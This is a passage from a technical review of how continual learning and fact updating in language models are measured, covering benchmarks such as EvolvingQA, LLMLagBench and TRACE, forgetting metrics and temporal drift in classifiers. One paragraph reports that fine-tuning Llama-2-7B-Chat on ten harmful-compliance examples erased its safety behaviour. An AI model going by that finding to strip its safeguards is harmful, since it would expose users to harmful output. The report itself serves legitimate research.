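Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Carpe Diem*, built EvolvingQA to test whether a model's facts have been updated. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from February to August 2023. Where a passage had changed, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 decide whether the facts were different and, if so, write one question with an outdated and an updated answer. GPT-3.5 then removed pairs whose answers meant the same thing and questions that the passage did not support. This produced between 1,672 and 8,462 questions a month. The researchers also made about 30,000 or more questions a month on new facts, and a fixed set of 49,504 on passages that never changed.

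Kim and colleagues pretrained a T5 model on all of February's Wikipedia, then continued training it each month on only the articles that had changed. By August, after six rounds of ordinary pretraining, the model gave the updated answer to 2.05% of that month's questions and the outdated answer to 2.10%. A copy that had stopped at February gave the updated answer to 2.33%. In a second test, run every month, three updated versions of the model had to choose between the two answers. In 17 of the 18 results, they chose the outdated answer more than half the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models remain outdated.

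That conclusion is too strong, because the model had barely learned the old answers. Before updating, it gave the February answer to 2.30% of the March questions and the March answer, which it had not yet seen, to 2.41%. When it had to choose between the two, it picked the outdated answer only 52% to 54% of the time. A model that had learned the old facts would have picked them nearly every time. So for most of these questions there was no old answer to overwrite, and the experiment mainly shows that a 737-million-parameter T5 learned little of either version.

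The questions can distinguish old knowledge from new. A version of the model that retrieved Wikipedia passages gave the updated answer to 23.87% of the March questions and the outdated one to 4.23%. This supports the benchmark, as Kim and colleagues say, though about 72% of the questions got neither answer.

They also found that updated models almost never got the new answer right when it was a number or a date. Passages with an edited fact changed the parameters much less than passages with a new fact did. They suspect that an edited passage looks so much like the old one that the model treats it as familiar.

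Some of the edits, again, did not reflect changes in the world. In the example the researchers gave GPT-3.5, the February version of an article ranked Alaska as the 16th largest country if it were independent, and the March version ranked it 17th. An editor had probably corrected the figure or changed the list it was based on.

A test of whether an old answer survives an update works better if the model is known to have learned that answer first. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, ensured this by inventing 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and training eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. They then replaced the answer in every paraphrase and continued training. Asked an open question, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked whether a given answer was correct, they confirmed both.

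This update would pass a test made up only of open questions and fail one that asked only "Is it still Draghi?" The training text never stated that the old answers had become false, and Davidson and colleagues point out that real text rarely does either. In some of their cases, accepting both answers may even be reasonable, because a disease can have two cures. But a central bank has only one head, so a test of that kind of fact should include the outdated name among the wrong answers, since a randomly chosen wrong name would be much easier to reject.

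### Questions with a date on them

Another kind of test dates every question and tracks how a model's score changes from one period to the next. It needs no list of old answers, so it suits new events better than replaced facts. For *REALTIME QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) published about 30 multiple-choice questions every Saturday, taken from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Over a year, GPT-3 answered 44.9% correctly without looking anything up and 66.5% when given articles from a Google search. The researchers estimate that around a tenth of the questions need no recent knowledge. One includes the news that Microsoft retired Internet Explorer that week, but answering it only requires knowing when the browser first came out.

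Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) screened their questions more strictly for *LLMLagBench*. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions, and checked each by hand. They kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered accurately before the news came out, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, and rejected questions like the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. A statistical program then looks for sudden drops in a model's score along the timeline, which should mark where the model's training data end.

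A tester should not rely only on asking a model for its cutoff, because the answer can be wrong. In these results, the cutoff given by Grok-4, which xAI released in 2025, was November 2023, but the model answered well on events up to late 2024.

They also show how refusals can distort a score. Claude Sonnet 4, another 2025 model, averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023 and 0.93 on events from then until December 2024. The researchers suggest that its developer first pretrained it on data up to early 2023, then added a smaller amount of later text. But the model declined to answer 28.7% of the earlier questions and 46.8% of the later ones. If a refusal scores zero, its average on the questions it did answer was about 1.75 in both periods. It may have refused more of the later questions because it knew less about those events, or because its training made it more cautious about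 them. Pęzik and colleagues had told the models not to speculate, so their test cannot distinguish these explanations. Comparing a model's scores before and after an update would raise the same problem if the update changed how readily the model refuses.

Fixed sets of this kind also age. *EvoWiki* (2024) sorts facts into stable, evolved and uncharted, its term for new, by comparing the state of the world in September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024. For a model with a cutoff in June 2026, none of the uncharted facts is still new, so someone has to sort them again. An old answer key can also mark a model's up-to-date answers wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) therefore scores models twice on time-sensitive questions from five well-known collections, once against the published key and once against the current web. Software can avoid the problem by writing new questions on demand. *OKBench*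 (2025) describes an open-source system that produces around 2,000 questions from the news each time a tester runs it.

### How the question is put

A model's score also depends on the form of the test. T5 learned to fill gaps anywhere in a sentence during pretraining, so fill-in sentences suit it. GPT-2 only continues text from left to right, and most of the 2021 sentences about new facts have the gap at the beginning, so Jang and colleagues tested GPT-2's new knowledge with questions instead. Any difference between the two models' scores on new facts may therefore come partly from the difference in tests.

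Exact matching can also mark correct answers wrong. After one training pass through the news, T5 named "Andrew M. Cuomo" as governor of New York, but this counted as an error because the answer key had "Andrew Cuomo".

Many models also need a little training before they answer in the expected form. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-2 one pass over 5,000 examples similar to the test, and Kim and colleagues gave T5 one pass over 80,000 questions on unchanged topics. Both limited the tuning to a single pass so that the model would learn the format rather than the facts. Even one pass may have been too much. After this tuning, GPT-2 updated with the replay method scored higher on old facts than it had at the start, and Jang and colleagues suspect that the tuning helped it recover those facts. Without the tuning, though, a model may have stored a fact but fail to produce it in the right form. Both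 teams gave the same tuning to a copy without the update, but this control works only if the tuning affects the two copies equally.

Asking a question without a date assumes that the model and the tester take the same year as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this by asking models when recurring events had last taken place. If a model encoded the current year consistently, its answers would all point to a year near its cutoff. Instead, every model's answers were scattered across different years, and most pointed to years well before the cutoff.

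Writing the date into the question has lowered the scores of models that answer from memory. When Kim and colleagues began each question with words such as "As of May 2023", scores fell significantly, and the models sometimes gave that date as the answer when asked when something happened. Kasai and colleagues found that adding a date lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 45.8% to 39.7% on about 180 questions from six weeks of quizzes. They suggest that the model had rarely seen such recent dates in training. When GPT-3 also received news articles with their dates, its accuracy rose slightly. Dates help a model that has learned to use them, such as the T5 model that Dhingra and colleagues trained on dated text.

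A test should also ask about past years, because questions about current facts alone can't show whether the model has forgotten earlier answers. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes further training of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, on real facts whose answers had changed between 2001 and 2023, such as the head coach of a team. For facts that this training did not rehearse, the model lost about 25% of the past-year answers it had originally got right.

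A model may also have memorized only the wording of a fact. After seeing "The head of the bank is Christine Lagarde" several times, it may complete that sentence but fail when the question is worded differently. To make copying harder, Jang and colleagues translated the sentences of NewLAMA-Easy into German and back. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) goes further by training a model on 20 facts one after another and testing each with questions that never repeat the training sentence. It also puts the fact in the original model's prompt and asks the same questions, which shows what the model can do when it certainly has the information.

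Öncel and colleagues tested for memorization in their web-scale experiment. Only about 1% of the Daily Oracle questions came from articles in the models' training text. They wrote a second set of questions from articles the models had trained on, and the gains were about the same on both sets. If the models had simply memorized pages, the gains should have been much larger on the second set.

### Answers a model could have guessed

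A correct answer about a recent event shows that a model has learned of the event only if the model could not have worked out the answer beforehand. In *Carpe Diem*, one question on supposedly new facts asks for the name of the railway station in Niimi where three lines meet (the answer is "Niimi station"). Another asks who proposed to scrap the French television licence fee "if re-elected as president in 2022". The T5 model trained on no text from after February got both right. It correctly answered 4.82% of the March questions on new facts, close to its 5.17% on unchanged facts.

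Earlier reporting can also reveal an answer. Dai and colleagues tried to exclude such cases from Daily Oracle. They had a language model score each question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, one of which was that nobody could answer it before the article appeared. They kept questions that scored at least 13 out of 14, so a question that scored 1 on that criterion could still pass if it got full marks on the others. One of their published examples asks how many US states the path of the total solar eclipse of April 2024 will cross, which astronomers had worked out years earlier. Another asks whether the key prosecution witness in Donald Trump's hush money trial will be someone other than Michael Cohen, whom the press had long expected to testify.

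*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) raises the same doubt about its own questions. They come from articles dated 17 and 18 November 2025, months after the tested models' cutoffs, but earlier text may still have hinted at some of the events.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses the date on which an answer became settled to distinguish recall from forecasting. If that date falls before the model's cutoff, the model may be recalling the outcome; otherwise it has to reason its way to a forecast. To test updating, a tester would also need to compare that date with the end of the new training text. An article's publication date is a poor substitute, because an article published in May can report something that had been common knowledge since March.

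A model can sometimes guess the answer to a question from the fact that it was asked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Newspapers then write less about it, so a program that draws questions from later news will seldom ask about the company's results for the following year. A model asked about those results can infer that the company probably survived. The paper names Daily Oracle as one of the question sets that researchers created this way, after the events.

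Öncel and colleagues continued pretraining six models, which then gained an average of 4.3 points of F1 on questions about events after the original cutoff. The researchers also wrote questions from pages published after the new training text ended, so that no model could have read the answers. Five of the six models improved on these questions too, and the average gain was 2.8 points. They take this as further evidence that the models had not memorized pages. It also means that much of the main gain may not come from learning the events. The models may have become better at guessing from recent background, or at answering true-or-false questions. To isolate the gain from learning new facts, a tester would have to subtract the gain on events that the training text could not have covered, which would leave about 1.5 points on these averages.

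## How can one tell whether a model has kept its tasks?

To check whether a model has kept its tasks, testers keep a test set for each task, run all the sets again after every stage of training, and look for scores that have fallen. They usually assume that the right answers have stayed the same, whereas testing updated facts begins with a list of what has changed in the world.

### The accuracy matrix

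Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed what is now the usual way to record these scores. They write R(i, j) for a model's accuracy on the test for stage j after training on stage i. Take an invented model that learns to label tweets by party, then to give reviews a star rating, then to sort news articles by topic. Its scores, in percent, might be:

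| | Party test | Stars test | Topic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| After stage 1 (party) | 90 | 30 | 25 |
| After stage 2 (stars) | 80 | 70 | 29 |
| After stage 3 (topic) | 70 | 65 | 85 |

The average accuracy is the mean of the last row, 73.3%. Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier stages. For every stage but the last, the tester subtracts the score right after that stage from the final score, then averages the differences. With T stages,

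BWT = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], summed over j = 1 to T − 1.

Here that is ((70 − 90) + (65 − 70)) / 2 = −12.5 points. A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting.

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on stages the model has not yet reached. If b(j) is the score on stage j before any training,

FWT = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)], summed over j = 2 to T.

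In the example, it is ((30 − 20) + (29 − 25)) / 2 = 7 points. Learning party labels made the model a little better at star ratings before it had trained on them.

Backward transfer means little on its own. A model that learns nothing has nothing to forget, so its backward transfer is zero, but its average accuracy here would be only 31.7%. More training on each task can also increase forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network to read handwritten digits in 20 stages, rotating the digits to a different angle in each. Ordinary training gave a backward transfer of −8 points with one pass through each stage's data and −40 points with five.

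### Eight tasks in a row

*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a sequence of eight tasks for language models, each with 5,000 training examples. In one of the two orders that *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) lists, the model first learns to judge the stance of Chinese social media posts. It then learns to classify statements about US interest rates, summarize city council meetings, complete Python code, answer school science questions, solve two kinds of arithmetic problem and simplify German news.

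The researchers trained five chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an early open model from Meta, finished with an average score of 48.7 and a backward transfer of −8.3 points. (The 2017 formula would give about −9.5, because it divides by one less than the number of tasks, while theirs divides by the number of tasks.) When they replayed 10% of the earlier data, backward transfer was slightly positive for all five models.

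These figures cover only the eight tasks, so Wang and colleagues also gave each model six general tests before and after the sequence. Llama-2-7B-Chat's average fell by only 2.6 points, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 26.1% to 3.5%, while its score on questions in many languages rose from 23.5 to 33.2. With replay, the mathematics score ended at 3.0%, even though backward transfer was +2.6 points. A model can therefore keep its tasks and still lose a skill that they don't test.

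The form of the training answers may explain part of that loss. The answers in TRACE's arithmetic tasks are bare numbers, so the model may have learned to answer immediately even when it could solve a problem only by writing out the steps. Scores on a reasoning test rose after training on the science questions, whose answers include explanations, and fell after training on the other tasks.

Scoring rules can have a similar effect. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), four of TRACE's tasks require the output to match the reference answer exactly. A model that writes "The answer is B" instead of "B" would score zero, the same as if it had chosen wrongly. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. Each of its three tasks requires a different format, so a model that uses one task's format in another loses points even if it knows the answer.

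### Systems that learn from experience

Newer benchmarks often test a whole system, which may learn by keeping notes or past conversations instead of changing its parameters. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. In the database task, a system answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under obscure table and column names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so it helps to remember what the column "vrf" means from earlier questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of the system's knowledge wrong.

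They run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. The difference is the gain, which they divide by the most the system could have gained:

normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

The best of the twelve systems was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, at 25.4%. The other eleven ran on Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 or one of two Gemini models, and newer versions have since replaced all of these. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for most of their comparisons, but with GPT-5.4 the memory system Mem0 had a gain of 20.2%, compared with 20.1% for the full history.

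Gain shows whether experience helped. Unlike backward transfer, it doesn't show whether the system could still answer the first questions, because the system never returns to them. The researchers come closer with a separate stability score, the gain on the first question after each change of conditions, when only older experience can help. None of the systems they tested changed its parameters, so the results don't show how much a model forgets through training.

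Other 2026 benchmarks use longer or more varied task sequences. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares sequential runs with independent runs over five streams of 100 subtasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) arranges assignments from 89 professional roles into 120 series of five. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), each task is a small machine-learning research project.

### What else affects the score

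The order of the tasks matters because all later training can damage the first task, while no training follows the last. TRACE's two arithmetic tasks come sixth and seventh in one of its orders and first and second in the other. Eight tasks can be arranged in 40,320 orders, but researchers usually try only a few. In *OnEDIT*, Lee, Lee and colleagues averaged their results over two or three orders for each benchmark. Averaging reduces the effect of a lucky order but hides how much the order mattered. When a task changes over time, its data is ordered by date, and Luu and colleagues use a separate measure of how performance decays over the years.

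The matrix also depends on knowing where one stage ends and the next begins. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning*, distinguish hard boundaries from blurry ones, where examples of different tasks arrive mixed together. Without clear boundaries, a tester can still run every test at regular intervals and record the results in a matrix with more rows than tasks, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato allow for.

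Test results also depend on whether the system is given each input's task at test time. If it is, the developer can train separate added parameters for each task and switch between them, which prevents most forgetting. Lee and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the data arrive in one stream without task labels and the model trains on each example only once. They trained T5 on four classification tasks with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices. The model averaged 48.8%, compared with 74.0% when trained on all the tasks together.

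Some models have already trained on the tasks before the test begins. Wang and colleagues rejected older sequences made from news topics and Amazon and Yelp reviews because these datasets are in Flan, a widely used collection of instructions for training language models. With this earlier training, a model starts with a high score and has less to learn from the sequence. It may also seem to resist forgetting when it actually learned the task long before. TRACE now has the same problem, since all its datasets date from 2023 or earlier and newer models may have trained on them. Testing the model before stage 1 shows how well it can already do each task, but not where it learned to.

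Researchers also measure forward transfer against different reference points. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used a network with random parameters. That suits a small image network, but almost any pretrained language model would look good by comparison, so *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses the pretrained model instead. Lee and colleagues define forward transfer as the score right after training on a task minus a reference score for the same task. Their averages on the four classification tasks imply reference scores of about 79% to 94%, too high for an untrained model, so the reference is presumably a model trained on that task alone. Their values are all negative, from about −5 to −59 points across the benchmarks, and readers can't compare them with values from the other two papers.

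The choice of reference also changes how large a loss seems. In a version of TRACE with 500 examples per task, separate models for each task averaged 57.6, one model trained on all the tasks together averaged 52.3, and one trained on them in sequence averaged 23.0. The model trained in sequence therefore scored about 35 points below the separate models and about 29 below the one trained on all the tasks together.

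### Lost knowledge or lost access?

A model can fail an old test without having lost any knowledge. GEPA, one of the methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, rewrites the instructions in the model's prompt without changing its parameters, so the training can't erase anything from them. It raised performance on finance questions by almost 40% during the finance stage, but after the biology stage the finance score was nearly back where it had started.

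Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, looked for the same effect in models whose parameters do change. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They pretrained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them (Task 0). Next they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people who were not in its earlier training data (Task 1). Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1 and recovered to only about 20% by the end.

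To test whether the model still had the facts, the researchers took copies of it at many points in training. They fine-tuned each copy for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions and tested it on the other half. The practice questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored close to zero. The copies scored nearly 100% after the first 150 steps and 96% at the end of Task 1.

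Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They attribute the fall to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a given task, and summarize their view as "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge". The plus sign is misleading, since a model needs both to answer at all. The lost alignment must also involve more than a forgotten answer format, because both tasks used the same kinds of question. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and that a wrong start makes the rest wrong too.

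The evidence from real models is weaker. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that made it comply with harmful requests, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. The model might have recovered its earlier behavior, but refusing is simple enough that it could also have learned it again from the ten examples. A fairer test would give the same ten examples to a model that had never had safety training. On TRACE, they found that a newer Llama model's score on a task sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded during later stages. Backward transfer uses only the final score, so it can depend heavily on where the sequence stops.

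A later study finds that some forgetting is real. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pretrained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate pools, so that, for example, no hometown in group A occurred in group B. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's pool. Recall of A's facts collapsed, then partly returned as the model learned the new facts, even though it never saw A's facts again. After that, recall slowly declined. When the new answers came from both pools, recall declined slowly and steadily without collapsing.

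Palit and colleagues' explanation is that training on the new people makes every answer in B's pool more likely, whatever the question. Suppose the model gives Boston, the right answer, a score of 6, Chicago 4 and Denver 3, and picks the highest. If only Denver is in B's pool and training adds 4 points to that pool, Denver wins with 7. Boston is still ahead of Chicago, so removing the 4 points makes Boston the model's answer again. They tested this by subtracting the part of the score change that A's facts about the same attribute had in common. The collapse disappeared, but the slow decline remained, because training had also changed scores in ways specific to each fact.

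The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, using real facts it already knew. After training on invented people with randomly assigned answers, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. After training on real products and their manufacturers, it never recovered. The researchers suggest that the general push toward the new answers stayed useful here because the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer. Removing the single strongest direction from each change in the model's weights restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

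Zheng and colleagues were right that much of a sudden fall in performance can be reversible, but the decline they reported from nearly 100% to 96% may be the beginning of lasting loss. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and their two kinds of new fact differed in other ways too, so it is still unclear how often old facts return without help. A hidden answer is as useless to a user as a lost one, but the developer may need only a little retraining to recover it.

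### When the score ought to fall

Backward transfer counts every change from an old right answer as damage, so it is misleading when facts change. Suppose a model correctly answers 100 questions about who holds various offices, and then ten of the offices change hands. A perfectly updated model changes those ten answers, so it scores 90 against the old answer key, and its backward transfer is −10 points. A model that learned nothing from the new text still scores 100, so its backward transfer is 0 and it looks better than the perfectly updated model.

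Before using the measure for facts, the tester must replace the old answers to those ten questions with the new ones. With the new answer key, the updated model scores 100 and the unchanged model 90, so their backward transfers become 0 and −10.

Even then, a single score isn't enough. A model that learned all ten new answers but forgot ten of the other 90 would score 90, the same as a model that learned nothing. The tester should therefore score the 90 unchanged questions separately, and can use ordinary backward transfer for them. For the ten changed questions, the tester can count new and old answers, as Kim and colleagues did. Questions that name a past date need no relabeling.

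Relabeling also requires checking that an old answer has become wrong. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* counts São Paulo's twin city as a changed fact, with Buenos Aires as the new answer, but a city can have several twins, so the previous answer may still be correct. On this version of the test, a method that trains the model partly to imitate its own earlier outputs seemed to do serious damage, as the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers then made a cleaner version that kept only facts with a single clear answer, filtered out cosmetic edits and gave credit for partly correct answers. On that version, the score on unchanged facts did not fall. They changed the training facts, the questions and the scoring all at once, so it isn't clear which of these had made the method look so harmful.

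## When a task's data change, does new pretraining or new task training help more?

A developer can update an outdated classifier by continuing to pretrain the underlying model on recent text, which is plentiful and needs no labels, or by fine-tuning the model on recent labelled examples, which someone usually has to pay for. Luu and colleagues, who built the party classifier, compared the two methods on GPT-2. Fine-tuning on recent labelled examples helped more on six of their eight tasks.

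### Eight tasks with a fixed test period

The eight tasks use four kinds of text. The model had to identify the political party of a tweet's author, or classify names in tweets as people, places or organizations. It had to sort technical terms in scientific papers into types such as "method" and "metric", or decide which of two AI conferences had published a paper. For news articles, it had to name the publisher, pick the main angle from a list of 15, or write a summary. It also had to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews.

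For each task, the researchers took a test set from one period and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-2 on similarly sized training sets from different periods. Because the test set was the same for every copy, differences in test difficulty could not affect the comparison. They then repeated this with test sets from other periods.

They condense the results into a temporal degradation score, or TD, which estimates how many points a model loses for each step in time between its training data and its test data. If S(t′→t) is the score of a model trained on data from period t′ and tested on period t, they calculate

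D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(t′ − t),

where the sign is −1 if the training data are older than the test data and +1 if they are newer. Suppose an invented classifier, tested on 2018 data, scores 90 when trained on 2018, 80 when trained on 2017 or 2019, and 70 when trained on 2016 or 2020. From 2016 to 2020, the values of D are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. They lie on a line that rises by 10 points a year, and this slope is the TD for 2018. Without the sign, the losses would form a V, and the best straight line through them would be flat. The TD for the whole task is the average over all test periods.

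Party classification had the highest TD, at 7.72, and Yelp star ratings had the lowest, at 0.26. Even 0.26 may overstate how much the star-rating classifier worsened over time, because the formula averages the absolute values of the slopes, so random ups and downs also raise TD. Star ratings were the only task whose scores showed no clear relation to the gap in time.

The score also combines losses from using old classifiers on newer data with losses from using new classifiers on older data. On tweets from 2020, a classifier fine-tuned on 2015 tweets scored 29.6 points lower than one fine-tuned on 2020 tweets. On tweets from 2015, the 2020 classifier scored 45.6 points lower than the 2015 one. A developer who trains a classifier now and uses it for the next five years faces the first, smaller loss, while the larger one matters only for labelling an archive.

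### New tweets or new labels?

Luu and colleagues compared the two remedies by continuing to pretrain GPT-2 on unlabelled text from either the earliest or the latest period, then fine-tuning it on old or recent labels. The table shows scores on the latest test period. Columns that mention "text" are for models with further pretraining, and the others are for GPT-2 without it. The scores are F1, except for summarization, where they measure overlap with a reference summary.

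| Task | Old labels | Old labels, old text | Old labels, recent text | Recent labels | Recent labels, recent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's party | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| Type of name in a tweet | 68.9 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| Type of scientific term | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| AI conference | 72.0 | 68.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 79.4 |
| Angle of a news article | 26.0 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 33.4 | 41.9 |
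| News publisher | 52.4 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 88.2 | 91.1 |
| News summary | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 31.8 | 31.6 |
| Yelp rating | 58.3 | 60.1 | 62.3 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

The party classifier trained on 2015 labels scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about the same as random guessing. Further pretraining on 2020 tweets added 2.4 points. Fine-tuning on 2020 labels instead added 29.6 points, and doing both added only 0.3 more. The pretraining tweets have no party labels, so pretraining on them teaches a model little about how each party talks.

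Unlike raw tweets, new labels also show that the balance between the parties had reversed. This gives them an advantage unrelated to language, but it probably accounts for only a small part of the gain. If only the proportions had changed, the classifier would have recognized each party's tweets about as often as it did in 2015, when it scored 91.4. By a rough calculation, it would have scored about 90 on the 2020 tweets. Most of the fall to 48.4 must therefore come from changes in what the two parties' politicians wrote.

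The result for scientific terms looks different. The old labels came from abstracts published between 1980 and 1999, and the test abstracts from 2010 to 2016. Further pretraining on recent papers raised the score from 57.2 to 66.8, a gain more than half as large as the gain from new labels. But pretraining on papers from 1980 to 1999 raised it to 66.4, so nearly all the improvement came from pretraining on scientific text, and only 0.4 points came from using recent papers.

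With old labels, recent text did better than old text on four of the eight tasks and worse on the other four. With recent labels, it did better on six, but by 1.4 points or less on five of those.

On the two remaining tasks, pretraining on recent text alone helped more than training on recent labels alone. For Yelp ratings, new labels didn't improve the score, presumably because the old ones were still good. For the AI conferences, recent text raised the score by 14 points and recent labels raised it by 13, but these figures are hard to trust because adding recent text to recent labels lowered the score from 85.0 to 79.4.

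The further pretraining was also short, at 10,000 steps or about 330 million tokens, whereas Öncel and colleagues used at least 6 billion tokens to update their models. Luu and colleagues conclude that pretraining on recent text is no substitute for recent labels. Their results support this for most of the tasks, but don't rule out larger gains from more pretraining.

### Thirty-six months of Reddit

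Another experiment from the same year kept the label proportions constant. Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, collected comments from five political forums on Reddit between March 2017 and February 2020. They had BERT, an early Google model, guess which forum each comment came from. Each forum contributed the same number of comments every month, so random guessing would always score about 20 out of 100.

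They further pretrained one version of BERT on a million comments from the month of the test, and another on comments spread evenly over all 36 months. Both sets came from the same two general news forums, so the comparison isolates the effect of the comments' dates. They likewise took the labelled comments either from the test month or from all the months.

With 20,000 labelled comments from all the months, BERT scored 43.84 after pretraining on news comments from a mix of months and 43.81 after pretraining on comments from the test month. When the labelled comments came from the test month instead, the scores were 46.02 and 46.12. Using labels from the test month therefore raised the score by more than two points, while using pretraining text from that month changed it by at most 0.1.

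Further pretraining mattered more when labels were scarce. With only 2,000 labelled comments from mixed months and no further pretraining, BERT scored 35.95. Using labels from the test month raised this to 37.59, but pretraining on mixed news comments raised it to 39.11. So a developer with few labels may gain more from further pretraining than from newer labels, even if the pretraining text isn't especially recent.

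Text from the right month did make BERT better at its pretraining task of filling in missing words. Proper nouns were under 5% of the hidden words and word parts but produced 37% of the improvement. Many of them came from news events, such as Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court in October 2018. But people in all five forums discussed Kavanaugh that month, so his name didn't help tell the forums apart. Röttger and Pierrehumbert found that two-thirds of the word parts behind the largest improvements appeared in more than one forum. The rest appeared in 1.28 comments on average, too few to affect the score.

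Two features of the design made it hard for recent text to help. The mixed comments included some from the test month, so the experiment compared recent text with partly recent text. The news forums also banned overtly partisan posts. When President Trump fired his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, users of different political forums described Tillerson in very different terms. BERT had little chance to learn those terms from the news forums. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect recent text to help more when an event matters to only one of the classes, as regional news does when the task is to identify a regional news site.

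### Does an old model get worse?

Training on newer labeled data can improve a classifier even if the old classifier performs as well as ever. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) therefore separate deterioration from adaptation. They measure deterioration by testing a fixed model on progressively newer data, and adaptation by training models on progressively newer data and testing them all on the same test set.

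They chose four tasks whose right answers don't depend on the date: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters in sentences from The New York Times, judging whether Amazon reviews are positive, and assigning Times articles to subjects such as sports or business. RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, clearly got worse over time only at assigning subjects. After fine-tuning on articles from 1987 to 1989, it scored 84.2 on articles from 1990 to 1992 but 78.2 on articles from 2002 to 2004. Fine-tuning on articles from 1999 to 2001 instead raised its score on the 2002 to 2004 articles to 86.6.

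After fine-tuning on tweets from 2014, RoBERTa scored 67.5 on tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019. The 2019 tweets were probably just easier, because all four versions that the researchers tested on both 2018 and 2019 tweets scored about ten points higher on the later ones, whatever the year of their labels. Labels from 2018 still raised the score on 2019 tweets to 80.0, so a model that shows no deterioration can still benefit from adaptation.

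Agarwal and Nenkova also tried two ways to adapt models without new human labels. In the first, they pretrained the model further on the new period's text, then fine-tuned it again on the old labels. In the second, called self-labeling, they used a model trained on the old labels to label the new text, then trained a second model on both sets. The table shows BERT's average gain in F1 points over a model trained only on the oldest labels.

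| Method | Names in tweets | Amazon reviews | Article subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human labels | 1.1 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| Further pretraining on new text | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Self-labelled new text | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

With RoBERTa, further pretraining lowered the scores on names and article subjects, while self-labeling improved all three tasks by between 1.0 and 1.8 points.

One plausible reason a model can learn from its own labels is that a new tweet often mixes familiar clues with unfamiliar words. The first model gets the label right from the familiar clues, and the second model then learns to associate the unfamiliar words with that label. This can't work if the familiar clues have changed meaning, because the first model's labels will then be wrong.

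Self-labeling even beat new human labels at finding names, but the comparison favored self-labeling because its training set also included the old human labels, while the models given new human labels trained on the new labels alone. Training on human labels from both periods worked better than self-labeling. The test of further pretraining was also weak, because the new text was only the task data with the labels removed, which for names meant 2,000 tweets a year.

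*TARDIS* (Shin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabelled text in a third way. It estimates from the text how a model's internal representations differ between periods, then shifts them toward the target period while the model is running. The paper reports better results on tasks without any change to the model's parameters.

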